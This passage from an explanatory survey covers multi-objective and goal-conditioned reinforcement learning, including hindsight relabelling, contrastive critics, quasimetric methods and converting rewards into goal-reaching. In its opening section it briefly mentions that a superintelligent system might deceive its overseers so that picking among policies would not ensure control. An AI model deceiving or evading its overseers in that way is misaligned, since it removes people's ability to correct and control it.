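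Vamplew and colleagues want people to use this flexibility to repeatedly review and adjust the agent. The agent learns its set of policies, and an overseer chooses one, watches the results, and can then choose another or add an objective. They think this is necessary because the engineers who build a system are rarely experts in ethics or law, people disagree about values, and priorities change. Separate objectives also allow better explanations. A car could report that turning left took a few seconds longer but halved the chance of hitting someone, whereas a scalar agent could report only that turning left had the higher value.

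Their safety argument starts from the pebble collector, which they, like Glukhov, compare to the paperclip maximiser. They say that using one simple reward to produce general intelligence would be dangerous even if it worked, and that the designer should add objectives for safety, law and ethics. In a more ordinary example, software agents trade home-generated electricity for their owners. Bluffing might raise an agent's reward but would be unacceptable in a real market.

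Extra objectives only protect against harms that somebody has thought of, and a designer who has thought of bluffing could also penalise it in a scalar reward. The two approaches differ in how easy it is to get the penalty right. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report that in their own work on avoiding side effects, single-objective agents were sometimes much harder to tune for safety than multi-objective ones. That is a reasonable ground for instructing agents with vector rewards, but it doesn't settle whether a single reward could make an agent intelligent.

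Vamplew and colleagues admit that multi-objective learning generally needs more computation, that this need grows with the number of objectives, and that its algorithms are less mature. They also accept that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers or reason in ways they can't follow, in which case letting them choose from several policies would not guarantee control. They still think such a system would be more transparent with several objectives than with one.

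## How agents are trained to reach stated goals

If an agent learns from several rewards, its user can change the trade-off between objectives later. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning aims for similar flexibility in which outcome the agent pursues. But an untrained agent seldom reaches a distant goal by accident, so most of its early attempts earn no reward. The main training methods differ in what the agent learns from those attempts.

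### One value function for many goals

*Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) presented DG-learning, an algorithm for goals that can change at any time. What the agent learned for one goal carried over well to others, and DG-learning beat Q-learning in a moderately large artificial environment with random outcomes. Kaelbling's HDG algorithm, described in *Hierarchical Distance to Goal*, divides the environment into regions around landmarks. The agent moves from one landmark to the next until it is near its goal.

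Storing a separate estimate for every combination of state, action and goal soon becomes impractical. With 1,000 states, 1,000 goals and four actions, there are four million combinations. In 2015 Tom Schaul and colleagues proposed universal value functions, in which a single neural network takes a state and a goal and estimates the return. Because all goals share the network, practice on one goal can improve the estimates for another. In the five-cell corridor, a network that has learned about goals 3 and 5 might estimate returns for goal 4 reasonably well. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) credits Kaelbling and Schaul's group with the formulation of goal-conditioned policies that researchers still use.

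A policy that receives a goal doesn't necessarily use it. For example, an agent that always walks right will end up in cell 5 whatever goal it is given. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (2026) calls a policy consistent if it is better at achieving a goal when aiming for that goal than when aiming for another. The paper also develops a measure of how much control the agent has over its future, and proves that the policy with the most control is the best one in some formulations of the problem but not in all.

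### Learning from failed attempts

Suppose an untrained agent in the corridor starts in cell 4 with the goal $g = 5$, and a run ends when the agent reaches its goal or has made two moves. The agent moves left twice, ending in cell 2. It earns no reward, so temporal-difference learning leaves every estimate at 0.

Hindsight relabelling, which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, gets something out of this run by pretending afterwards that the goal was cell 2. The algorithm keeps the moves, changes the goal in the record and recalculates the rewards:

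| Move | Reward with goal 5 | Reward with goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 4 to cell 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 3 to cell 2 | 0 | 1 |

The agent then learns from the last column. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, a first pass through the two moves gives cell 3 a value of 1 for goal 2, and a second pass gives cell 4 a value of 0.9. The agent has now learned a route from cell 4 to cell 2, although it was not told to go there.

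The substitution is valid because the goal affects only which moves the agent chooses, not their results. Moving left from cell 3 leads to cell 2 whatever the agent was trying to do. The algorithm must also be able to calculate the reward for the new goal, which is easy if it only has to check whether two states match. A run of 100 moves contains 5,050 pairs of an earlier and a later state, and each pair is an example of successfully getting from one to the other.

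Relabelling helps the agent reach cell 5 only indirectly. An agent that can reliably get to cell 4 is more likely to enter cell 5 by chance, and the network may generalise from nearby goals. But if the agent never enters cell 5, relabelling can't produce an example of entering it.

Some simpler methods skip the value function and treat every recorded action as the right one for reaching whatever state the agent reached later. This can preserve inefficient actions. Suppose an agent moves from cell 4 to 3, back to 4 and then to 5. It went left from cell 4 once and right once before reaching cell 5, so a policy that imitates the run will go left from cell 4 half the time when the goal is cell 5. A method that estimates values can learn that going right is quicker.

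### Predicting which states come later

Contrastive reinforcement learning gets its estimates by training a network to tell which future belongs to which action. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2025), in *A Single Goal Is All You Need*, use a version with the following steps:

1. Pick a state $s$ and the action $a$ that the agent took there from the stored runs.
2. Pick a state that came later in the same run. The number of steps ahead is random, and the probability falls by a factor of $\gamma$ with each extra step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the algorithm looks one step ahead 10% of the time, two steps 9% and three steps 8.1%.
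3. Mix this true future state with future states from other examples.
4. Train the critic, the network that scores the candidates, to give the true one the highest score.

The critic converts the state and action into one vector (a list of numbers), $\phi(s,a)$, and the candidate $x$ into another, $\psi(x)$. The critic's score is their dot product, $\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(x)$, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions.

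The scores turn out to measure the chance of reaching a goal. Let $p(x \mid s,a)$ be the probability that step 2 picks $x$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $p(x)$ be the share of $x$ among all the future states the algorithm picks. Their ratio, $\rho(x) = p(x \mid s,a)/p(x)$, indicates how much more common $x$ is after this action than in general. If the critic has to choose between $x$ and $y$, the probability that $x$ is the true future is

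$$\frac{\rho(x)}{\rho(x) + \rho(y)}$$

The critic turns its scores into probabilities with the same formula, using $e^{\text{score}}$ in place of $\rho$. It therefore predicts best when its score equals $\log \rho(x)$ plus a constant. A constant that differed between actions would distort comparisons between them, so the training includes a penalty that holds it at a fixed value.

For example, suppose cell 5 makes up 10% of all sampled futures, 40% of those that follow a right move from cell 4, and 5% of those that follow a left move. The ratios are 4 and 0.5, so the ideal scores are about 1.39 and −0.69. Both ratios divide by the same overall share of cell 5, so the action with the higher score is also the one more likely to lead there.

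The distribution $p(x \mid s,a)$ is the successor measure, the discounted distribution of states the agent will visit after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Multiplying the probability of $g$ by $1/(1-\gamma)$ gives the expected return for an agent that receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends at $g$. The critic therefore learns a value function by distinguishing true futures from false ones, without using rewards. However, these futures reflect the policies that produced the stored runs, which may have been poor. The agent improves by choosing actions with high scores, collecting new runs and training the critic again.

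### Practising only the hardest goal

Liu and colleagues trained an agent to reach a hard goal without the easier goals that researchers usually assume it needs first. The agent gets one observation of the finished task, such as a block in the correct bin, and aims for it on every attempt. Liu and colleagues expected this to fail because the critic's scores for the goal should be meaningless until the agent first succeeds.

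Researchers tested the single-goal agent on four simulated tasks: moving a block between bins, putting a lid on a box, inserting a peg into a hole, and finding the end of a spiral maze. Random actions never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at each robot task and 400,000 at the maze. The single-goal agent first succeeded after an average of 9,329 attempts with the block, 3,197 with the lid, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze. Before that, it learned to move its hand, then to push objects and then to pick them up. Different training runs of the same algorithm found different solutions. One agent flicked the block over the wall of the bin, and another lifted it and put it down gently.

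The agent did considerably better than one that practised a range of human-chosen goals, from easy to hard. Liu and colleagues also compared it with three versions of soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for learning from reward. One received a reward only near the goal, another added hindsight relabelling, and the third received a dense reward, which measures progress at every step. All three rarely reached the goal. The agent with the dense reward increased its reward during training but did not learn how to finish the task. A method that proposes its own halfway goals had some success, but only in the maze.

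Although the agent aims only for the hard goal, it updates its policy using many goals taken from its stored runs. Performance dropped when Liu and colleagues restricted this training to the hard goal too. The method also stopped working well when they replaced the critic's dot product with an ordinary network that takes the state, action and goal together. This suggested that the exploration came from the way the critic represents states, but Liu and colleagues could not explain how.

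### An implicit reward inside the critic

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offer an explanation. They assume that training makes $\phi(s,a)$ match the average representation of the states that follow. Choosing the action with the highest score then amounts to maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \psi(s_t)^\top \psi(g)\right]$$

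The agent is trained to maximize an expected return in which the reward at each step is the similarity between the current state's representation and the goal's. It therefore heads for states that its critic scores as similar to the goal, even if those scores are wrong.

At first the critic has learned no differences between states, so it represents them all as similar to the goal. In the corridor, an agent that starts in cell 1 might spend its first runs in cells 1 and 2. Training teaches the critic to distinguish the futures of these cells, and what all the representations have in common doesn't help with that. Since each representation has a fixed length, training removes the common part, including the resemblance to the goal, to make room for useful differences. Cells 1 and 2 then resemble the goal less, while cells 3 and 4 still resemble it, so the agent moves on to them. Once it reaches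 cell 5, the true futures include the goal. Training then makes the states along the successful route more similar to the goal, and the agent starts to repeat the route.

Bastankhah and colleagues tested this account by changing the representations directly. In a maze with four rooms, they gave a patch in one room the same representation as the goal. The agent visited the patch often, sometimes detouring there on its way to the real goal. When they gave all the states in a room the opposite of the goal's representation, the agent avoided the room and found another route. These are good tests because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the behaviour that the theory predicts.

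The explanation doesn't depend on using a neural network. A simple version that stores a list of numbers for each state in a table also learned the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. A version that stores one similarity score for each pair of states needed about 100 times as many samples. However, the proof that visited states lose their resemblance to the goal assumes that the goal's representation does not change and that all representations have the same length. Liu and colleagues did not fix the length of theirs, so the proof may not apply to everything that happened in the original experiments. It also doesn't guarantee how quickly the agent will find a goal.

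### Joining short trips into long ones

Distance-based methods learn how many steps separate one state from another. In an environment without randomness, let $d^*(s,g)$ be the smallest number of steps from $s$ to $g$. Going through some third state $w$ can't be quicker than the shortest route, which gives the triangle inequality:

$$d^*(s,g) \le d^*(s,w) + d^*(w,g)$$

If $w$ lies on a shortest route, the two sides are equal. A quasimetric is a function that obeys this inequality, is never negative and gives each state a distance of 0 from itself. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can depend on direction. For example, jumping off a ledge takes less time than climbing back up.

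The inequality lets an agent bound the length of a trip it has never made in one go by joining shorter trips. If one recorded run goes from cell 1 to cell 3 and another goes from cell 3 to cell 5, the distance from cell 1 to cell 5 is at most $2 + 2 = 4$. The inequality also applies to values. Suppose the agent receives a single reward of 1 for reaching its goal, undiscounted if it starts there. The best possible value is then $V^*(s,g) = \gamma^{d^*(s,g)}$, so adding distances means multiplying values. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each two-step trip has a value of 0.81, and the four-step trip has a value of $0.81 \times 0.81 \approx 0.656$.

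Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, turn this into a learning rule. For states more than one step apart, the ideal update is

$$V(s,g) \leftarrow \max_w V(s,w)\,V(w,g)$$

Temporal-difference learning passes value back one step at a time, so a trip of 4,000 steps needs a chain of about 4,000 updates, and errors can build up. Joining two paths of equal length doubles the length covered, so twelve doublings are enough for 4,096 steps.

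Choosing the midpoint $w$ is the hard part. If a network estimates the values, taking the maximum over every state favours the midpoint whose value the network overestimates most, such as one on the far side of a wall. Park and colleagues therefore consider only states the agent passed through between $s$ and $g$ in a single recorded run, and replace the maximum with a softer version. This makes training much more stable, but the rule no longer joins separate runs directly. In the example above, no run contains both cell 1 and cell 5, so the agent has to rely on the network to generalise.

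They tested the method on recorded data from simulated robots. In one environment, a humanoid crosses a giant maze, and in the others a robot arm solves Lights Out puzzles, in which each button also switches its neighbours. Some tasks take thousands of steps. The table gives average success rates in per cent:

| Method | Humanoid maze | 4×5 puzzle | 4×6 puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step temporal differences | 3 | 19 | 13 |
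| Step counts from recorded runs | 79 | 47 | 37 |
| Contrastive learning | 62 | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier quasimetric network | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Transitive RL | 79 | 97 | 51 |

Transitive RL clearly helps with the puzzles. In the maze, it does no better on average than learning from the number of steps in recorded trips. On more ordinary tasks, its lead over the next-best method is smaller.

*Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a network whose distance estimates obey the triangle inequality whatever its weights are. The training method picks a waypoint that the agent passed $k$ steps after $s$, and moves the estimated distance from $s$ to the goal towards $k$ plus the estimated distance from the waypoint to the goal. Most waypoints are several steps ahead, which spreads information quickly, but some are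 only one step ahead, which keeps neighbouring estimates consistent. In a giant maze with a humanoid agent, this mixture succeeded 26.5% of the time, while training with only one-step waypoints never succeeded, even though the network still obeyed the triangle inequality.

Across their simulated tasks, the method succeeded 36.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for the best alternative. It also crossed an even larger maze in 27.6% of attempts after training only on trips of up to four metres, while no other method exceeded 0.5%. The alternative, which plans through intermediate goals, did better on most tasks in which a robot arm worked from camera images. Zheng and colleagues then gave a real robot arm photographs of finished arrangements. Its training data contained only single short tasks, but the arm could combine them, though not yet reliably. It moved two objects correctly in 10 of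 15 attempts, three objects in 4 attempts, and four objects in 2 attempts. The best of the other methods succeeded in 6, 1 and 0 attempts, respectively.

All this becomes harder when outcomes are random. Suppose an icy bridge gets an agent to its goal in two steps half the time and otherwise drops it into a river it can't escape, while a path always takes four steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bridge is worth $0.5 \times 0.81 = 0.405$ and the path 0.656. A learner that looks for the shortest recorded trip will prefer the bridge because it counts only the successful crossings. *RL without TD learning* (Park, 2025) lists randomness among the method's open problems and notes that many real environments seem random because an agent can't observe everything.

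### Describing a goal by its distances

Distances can also describe the goal. In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) replace a goal with a list of its distances from every state. In the corridor, cell 5 becomes (4, 3, 2, 1, 0) and cell 2 becomes (1, 0, 1, 2, 3). They prove that this list contains enough information for an optimal policy and is unaffected by noise that has no effect on reaching the goal. For example, two photographs of the same arrangement in different light get the same list.

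In practice the agent has to learn a compressed version. With one standard algorithm, this version raised average success on 13 simulated tasks from 34% to 41%. But it failed completely on two puzzles that used camera images, which the same algorithm solved 22% and 65% of the time with the original images as goals. It probably failed because it processes the goal separately from the current image, so the network can't compare the two in detail. When Park and colleagues made the ordinary algorithm process the images separately, it failed too.

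It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from more accurate distances. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* points out that earlier comparisons changed both the representation and the procedure for learning it, so they can't separate the two effects. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) adds that an agent also needs to know which available action brings it closer to the goal, which distance alone doesn't directly indicate.

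### When a dense reward misleads

If sparse rewards are so hard to learn from, rewarding the agent for being closer to the goal seems an obvious remedy. Engineers often do this with a quadratic cost, which penalises the squared distance from the goal at every step. Lawrence and Mesbah (2025), in *Why Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Works*, show that this can favour the wrong behaviour. Let $x_t$ be the agent's position relative to the goal. They compare the quadratic objective with one that gives a reward close to 1 near the goal and almost nothing elsewhere:

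$$-\sum_t \gamma^t\, \tfrac{1}{2}\|x_t\|^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_t \gamma^t \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|x_t\|^2\right)$$

Suppose an agent can either stay at distance 1 forever, or spend three steps at distance 5 and then stay at the goal. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the objectives disagree:

| Plan | Quadratic objective | Goal-reaching objective |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at distance 1 | −5 | 6.07 |
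| Make the detour and reach the goal | −33.9 | 7.29 |

The quadratic objective penalises the detour so heavily that the agent never takes it. The goal-reaching objective penalises all distant states about equally, so its value depends mostly on when the agent reaches the goal and how long it stays there.

Lawrence and Mesbah prove a general inequality between the two. If $J_q$ is the quadratic objective and $J_g$ the goal-reaching one, then

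$$(1-\gamma)J_q \le \log\left[(1-\gamma)J_g\right]$$

This holds because the average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. A good quadratic score therefore guarantees a minimum goal-reaching score, but not the other way round. Both sides equal −0.5 if the agent stays at distance 1. For the detour, the left side is −3.39 and the right side is −0.32, so the quadratic score badly understates how good the plan is.

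They also trained controllers to swing up a double pendulum, two rods joined end to end, and balance it upright. Controllers trained with the goal-reaching objective balanced it consistently under one training algorithm but not under another. Those trained with the quadratic objective balanced it only briefly under the first algorithm and never under the second. This is one simulated task, and the choice of training algorithm also mattered. The result applies to quadratic costs, not to every dense reward, since a designer can add intermediate rewards without changing the best policy. The goal-reaching objective still gives little guidance far from the goal, so the agent has to plan far enough ahead to anticipate getting close to it.

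### Goals that don't fit

Most of these methods assume that the goal is a state, so they don't suit the walking robot or the meal planner, whose tasks have no final state. Even when a task has a final state, a photograph of it often specifies too much. If a picture of a tidy kitchen shows a mug 10 centimetres from the sink, an agent may waste effort putting the mug exactly there. Describing goals by distance doesn't solve this, because moving the mug takes steps, which changes the distances. A user who doesn't care about the mug needs a way to ask for any state in which the kitchen is tidy.

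Reaching a goal also differs from staying there. Transitive RL mainly uses a reward that the agent can get only once, while contrastive learning rewards every step at the goal. Suppose one plan reaches the goal on its first move and then leaves for good, and another arrives on the eleventh move and stays. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a single reward of 1 on arrival makes the quick plan worth 1 and the slow plan 0.35. Rewarding every step at the goal leaves the quick plan at 1 but raises the slow plan to 3.49. Success rates can hide this difference. Liu and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the agent was close enough to the goal at any moment. Lawrence and Mesbah trained their pendulum controllers for only 75 steps, so the controllers may not keep the pendulum upright indefinitely.

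A target state is an even worse way to express what to avoid, because "go to cell 5" doesn't forbid anything along the way. Bastankhah and colleagues made their agent avoid a room by editing its representations, which requires someone to know which states are dangerous. The danger also arises during training, since an agent that learns by trial and error has to make errors. In *Learning to Explore when Mistakes are Not Allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert propose training a separate safety policy to protect the agent while it explores, which makes avoiding harm a second objective alongside the stated goal.

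Agents still struggle to reach distant goals, even when those goals are ordinary states. The robot arm, for example, succeeded in two of 15 attempts with four objects. A common remedy is to give the agent a series of intermediate goals, but it may reach one in a way that makes the next impossible, just as a runner who reaches a corner at full speed may be unable to turn. In *A Tale of Two Goals*, Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026) gave agents the next two goals instead of one, so that they could prepare for the second while approaching the first. In navigation, balancing and locomotion tasks, these agents generally did as well as the alternatives with less experience.

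### Whether the agent really learns without rewards

"A Single Goal Is All You Need" says in its full title that skills emerge "without rewards, demonstrations, or subgoals". This is accurate about what people have to provide. Nobody wrote a reward function for the tasks, and the environment never sent the agent a score. The user supplied one example of the desired outcome, such as the molecule a chemist wants to synthesise.

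"Reward-free" is a less accurate description of what the agent maximises. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, when states are discrete, their objective is equivalent to maximising a reward of 1 whenever the agent is at the goal and 0 otherwise. Hindsight relabelling calculates such a reward each time it changes a goal. Contrastive learning doesn't calculate the reward at each step, but the critic's scores estimate the return that the reward would produce. The similarity that Bastankhah and colleagues found is a further reward, which the agent generates itself and which changes as the agent learns.

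These experiments are poor evidence against the claim that reward can express goals, but better evidence about how much an agent can learn from different forms of the same objective. The soft actor-critic agents with sparse rewards were also trying to reach the goal, but they hardly ever succeeded, even though their reward included a threshold for being close enough, which the single-goal agent did not need for training. A reward of 0 indicates only that the agent has not reached the goal. An algorithm built on the assumption that the reward is for reaching a state can also treat every other state the agent visits as a goal, and learn from how the agent got there.

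## Converting reward problems into goal problems and back

The single-goal agent and the agents with sparse rewards had the same objective, which raises the question of whether rewards and stated goals ever pose different problems. A goal is easy to convert into a reward by giving the agent 1 for being in the target state. The reverse is less obvious, because a reward like the walking robot's doesn't pick out any state to reach. *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals* (Zheng, Bastankhah and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn any discounted problem with a bounded Markov reward into the problem of reaching a single state.

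### Arriving soon, arriving surely and staying

Even the easy direction involves a choice, because "reach the goal" is ambiguous. Besides the difference between arriving and staying, there can be a conflict between arriving quickly and arriving at all. Take the icy bridge again, with its even chance of a two-step crossing or a permanent fall into the river. Suppose that the safe path now takes ten steps instead of four:

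| What the agent maximises | Bridge | Path | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of ever arriving | 0.5 | 1 | Path |
| Reward of 1 on arrival, γ = 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.349 | Bridge |
| −1 for each step until arrival, γ = 0.9 | −5.95 | −6.51 | Bridge |
| −1 for each step until arrival, no discount | −∞ | −10 | Path |

With the discount, staying in the river forever adds up to a total penalty of only 10, so the bridge is worth the risk. Koenig and Liu (2000), in *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, studied this problem for robots that work near staircases and steep slopes. They showed that with an undiscounted penalty for each action, the best plan is certain to reach the goal if any plan is. Neither discounted version guarantees this. They interpret discounting as a form of optimism about uncertain outcomes. For example, a discounting agent values a coin flip between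 arriving in 2 steps and arriving in 18 at 0.48, but a sure arrival in 10 steps at only 0.349.

The last row of the table is a stochastic shortest path problem. As in the Goal-MDP, the goal is a zero-cost, absorbing state, and the agent minimises the expected total cost without discounting. The standard theory assumes that at least one policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state, and that any policy without this guarantee has infinite expected cost from some state.

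If every route is risky, all policies can have infinite expected costs, and the criterion no longer ranks them. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, offer two remedies. One is to assign a finite penalty to failure. In their example, a traveller remembers a concert in another city only on the day it takes place. A business jet would almost certainly get there in time, but a cheap flight with a tight connection makes more sense because missing the concert wastes only the price of the ticket. The agent gives up and accepts the penalty whenever carrying on would cost at least as much on average. At the river, if falling in adds a penalty of $D$ to the cost of the two steps, the bridge costs $2 + D/2$ on average and the path costs 10. The agent should give up immediately if $D$ is below 4, take the bridge if $D$ is between 4 and 16, and take the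 path if $D$ is above 16.

The other remedy treats the penalty for failure as infinite, as climbers on Everest might treat death. It uses a lexicographic ordering: the climbers first maximise the probability of reaching the summit safely, and use cost only to choose between equally safe plans. Kolobov and colleagues show that a high enough finite penalty leads to the same policy.

### A discount as a chance of stopping

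Researchers already knew how to convert discounted reward problems into stochastic shortest path problems. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hansen, 2012) describes the standard method, which replaces the discount with a probability of $1-\gamma$ that the run ends after each step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a run lasts ten steps on average. An agent walking right from cell 1 of the corridor collects its reward on the fourth move only if the run has not ended after any of the first three. This happens with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$, which is the discounted value of cell 1.

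The final state in this version is an unusual goal because the agent reaches it whatever it does. The rewards collected along the way, written as negative costs, still determine which policy is best. The 2026 conversion also makes the reward determine where the run ends.

### Turning the reward into a destination

The construction has four steps:

1. Rescale the original reward $\tilde r$ to lie between 0 and 1, using $r = (\tilde r - r_{\min})/(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$.
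2. Add a success state $g_+$ and a failure state $g_-$, which the agent can never leave.
3. After each action $a$ in state $s$, send the agent to $g_+$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\,r(s,a)$ and to $g_-$ with probability $(1-\gamma)(1-r(s,a))$. Otherwise, with probability $\gamma$, let it continue as in the original problem.
4. Give the agent the goal $g_+$.

Each step ends the run with the same probability, $1-\gamma$, whatever the agent does. The reward affects only whether the ending is a success. The theorem is that, for every policy $\pi$,

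$$P_\pi(\text{reach } g_+) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the normalised return, a weighted average of the rewards that lies between 0 and 1. The policy most likely to reach $g_+$ is therefore the one with the highest return.

The proof considers when the agent first reaches $g_+$. To do so on step $h$, it must survive the previous $h-1$ steps, which has probability $\gamma^{h-1}$. Survival doesn't depend on the agent's states or actions, so a surviving agent is as likely to be in any given state as it would be at that point in the original problem. It then enters $g_+$ with probability $1-\gamma$ times its expected reward:

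$$P_\pi(\text{first reach } g_+ \text{ on step } h) = (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{h-1}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(s_{h-1},a_{h-1})]$$

The agent can enter $g_+$ for the first time only once, so adding these probabilities over all $h$ gives the theorem.

Suppose the reward is always 0.8 and $\gamma = 0.9$. At each step the agent succeeds with probability 0.08, fails with probability 0.02 and continues with probability 0.9. Its chances of succeeding on the first, second and third steps are 0.08, 0.072 and 0.0648, and its total chance of success is $0.08/(1-0.9) = 0.8$. The normalised return is also 0.8, because the average of a constant reward is that reward.

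In the corridor, where the policy matters, an agent that starts in cell 1 and always goes right reaches $g_+$ with probability $0.1 \times 0.729 \approx 0.073$. Flipping a coin at each step gives 0.027, and always going left gives 0. The policies rank in the same order as before, although even the best possible agent now doesn't reach $g_+$ about 93% of the time.

The conversion has two conditions. First, the designer has to treat a finished run as one that continues forever with an original reward of 0, and rescale those zeros too. This is necessary because rescaling can add a constant to every reward, and in the first version of the corridor a bonus of 0.5 per move made pacing forever the best policy. Second, the new problem must have no discount of its own. If the algorithm discounts by another 0.9, it solves the original problem with a discount of $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, which may have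 a different best policy.

The idea dates back at least to Zwick and Paterson (1996), who used it for two-player games in which one player tries to maximise a discounted total and the other to minimise it. They scaled the payoffs to between 0 and 1 and gave every move a fixed chance of ending in a winning or losing state. The value of the original game then equals the first player's probability of winning the new one. Toussaint and Storkey (2006) found the same identity in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes* by giving each run a random length and a yes-or-no reward at the end. The 2026 post applies the idea to goal-conditioned reinforcement learning.

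### Behaviour that no planning goal produces

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) argue in *Goals vs. Rewards* that every goal has a matching reward, but that some behaviour is optimal for some reward but not for any goal. This seems to contradict the post. They also tested how well people can write each kind of objective.

Rani and colleagues take their goals from classical planning, where a state is a set of facts, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and each action has a predictable effect on those facts. A goal is a list of facts that must be true at the end, and the shortest plan that achieves them is optimal. To compare goals with rewards, they add an action called exit, which ends the task.

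The paper converts a goal into a reward by rewarding the agent for each goal fact that is true when it exits, and giving no reward at any other time. Discounting then encourages the agent to finish quickly. However, the proof assumes that the agent is rewarded only if the whole goal is satisfied, while the formula rewards each fact separately. Suppose one of two goal facts is already true and the other would take ten moves. With a reward of 1 per fact and $\gamma = 0.9$, exiting now yields 1, while finishing first yields $2 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.70$, so the agent would exit with only one fact true. The proposition is still correct, because rewarding the agent only when all the goal facts are true fixes the formula.

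The other proposition is that a reward can make a detour optimal even when no list of final facts can. Suppose a robot can go from the kitchen to the hall directly or through the garden, and both routes leave everything in the same final state. No list of final facts makes the garden route optimal, because the direct route achieves the same facts in fewer moves. Rani and colleagues make it optimal with a reward of 0 for everything, under which all policies are equally good.

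That is a weak example because the zero reward makes every behaviour optimal, not just the detour. By their own definition it is underspecified, meaning that behaviours other than the intended one are also optimal. Skalse and Abate's reward for a single policy, which penalises every departure from that policy, is a better example. If the reward can depend on the whole state, it can make the garden route the only optimal one.

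This doesn't conflict with the 2026 theorem, because the two works use "goal" differently. Rani and colleagues use it to mean facts about the end of a plan in a world that the designer doesn't change. Zheng and colleagues add a new state to the world and change the probability of reaching it. Suppose that entering the garden earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. After the conversion, the garden route has a 10% chance of reaching $g_+$ and the direct route has none. The detour is now the best way to reach a goal, but that goal is $g_+$ rather than being in the hall.

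Adding facts to the model of the world also lets planning goals express more. With the fact "the robot has been in the garden", for example, an ordinary goal could require the detour. *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner, 2014) uses additions of this kind to convert soft goals, which are optional outcomes with a numerical value, into compulsory ones. Suppose a visit to the garden is worth 10 and costs 4. The conversion adds a compulsory goal that the planner can meet at the end, at no cost if the robot has visited the garden or at a cost of 10 if it hasn't. The plan with the visit then costs 4 and the plan without it costs 10, so the lowest-cost plan includes the visit. This works for any number of soft goals, because the cost of each converted plan is a constant minus the original plan's net value.

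### What the equivalence settles

The conversion preserves the ranking of all policies, because each policy's chance of success equals its normalised return. Zheng and colleagues observe that researchers often treat goal-reaching as a special case of reward maximisation. The conversion makes the reverse true as well, which is a good reason to stop arguing about which formulation is more general. But the conversion starts from a Markov reward with a fixed discount, so it can't express anything beyond what such rewards can. It doesn't help the meal planner without a memory, for example, because there is no suitable reward to convert.

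The new goal is also no easier to interpret than the old reward. Unlike a tidy kitchen, $g_+$ can't be photographed. It is the same empty label whether the reward was for tidying or for breaking plates, and all the information about what the designer wants is in the probabilities of reaching $g_+$. The designer still has to write the reward to set those probabilities, and can still get it wrong.

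The equivalence also doesn't imply that both versions are equally easy to learn. Even a much smaller change to the rewards can greatly affect learning time. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, studied agents that have to find a goal without prior knowledge. Earlier work had concluded that the time this takes could grow exponentially with the size of the problem. They proved that it becomes manageable if the agent receives a penalty for each action. With a reward only at the goal and estimates that start at zero, actions that led nowhere look as good as untried ones. A penalty makes the tried actions look worse, so the agent moves on to new ones.

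Zheng and colleagues give two reasons why their conversion may make learning harder. It replaces a reward at each step with a rare, random ending, which makes the results much noisier. It also delays feedback that a dense reward would provide immediately. Hindsight relabelling may not help, since $g_+$ is not one of the ordinary states the agent visits on failed attempts.

The conversion was tested on Cliff Walking, a grid of 48 cells in which the agent has to reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. The reward is 0 at the goal, −100 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. Rescaling turns these values into 1, 0 and 0.99, which can badly obscure a useful signal. With a discount of 0.9, an agent that wanders safely forever would reach $g_+$ 99% of the time, while one that reaches the real goal after ten moves would do so 99.35% of the time. Telling the two policies apart by their successes and failures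 would take thousands of runs, whereas in the original problem the difference between −1 and 0 is visible at every step.

Ordinary Q-learning, trained on 100,000 recorded moves from the original problem, quickly reached the real goal in every test. Four methods trained on the same number of moves from the converted problem struggled to match it: goal-conditioned Q-learning with and without hindsight relabelling, a contrastive method, and a method based on shortest distances. Relabelling made little difference. The distance method was designed for worlds without randomness, and the conversion makes every step random even if the original problem had no randomness.

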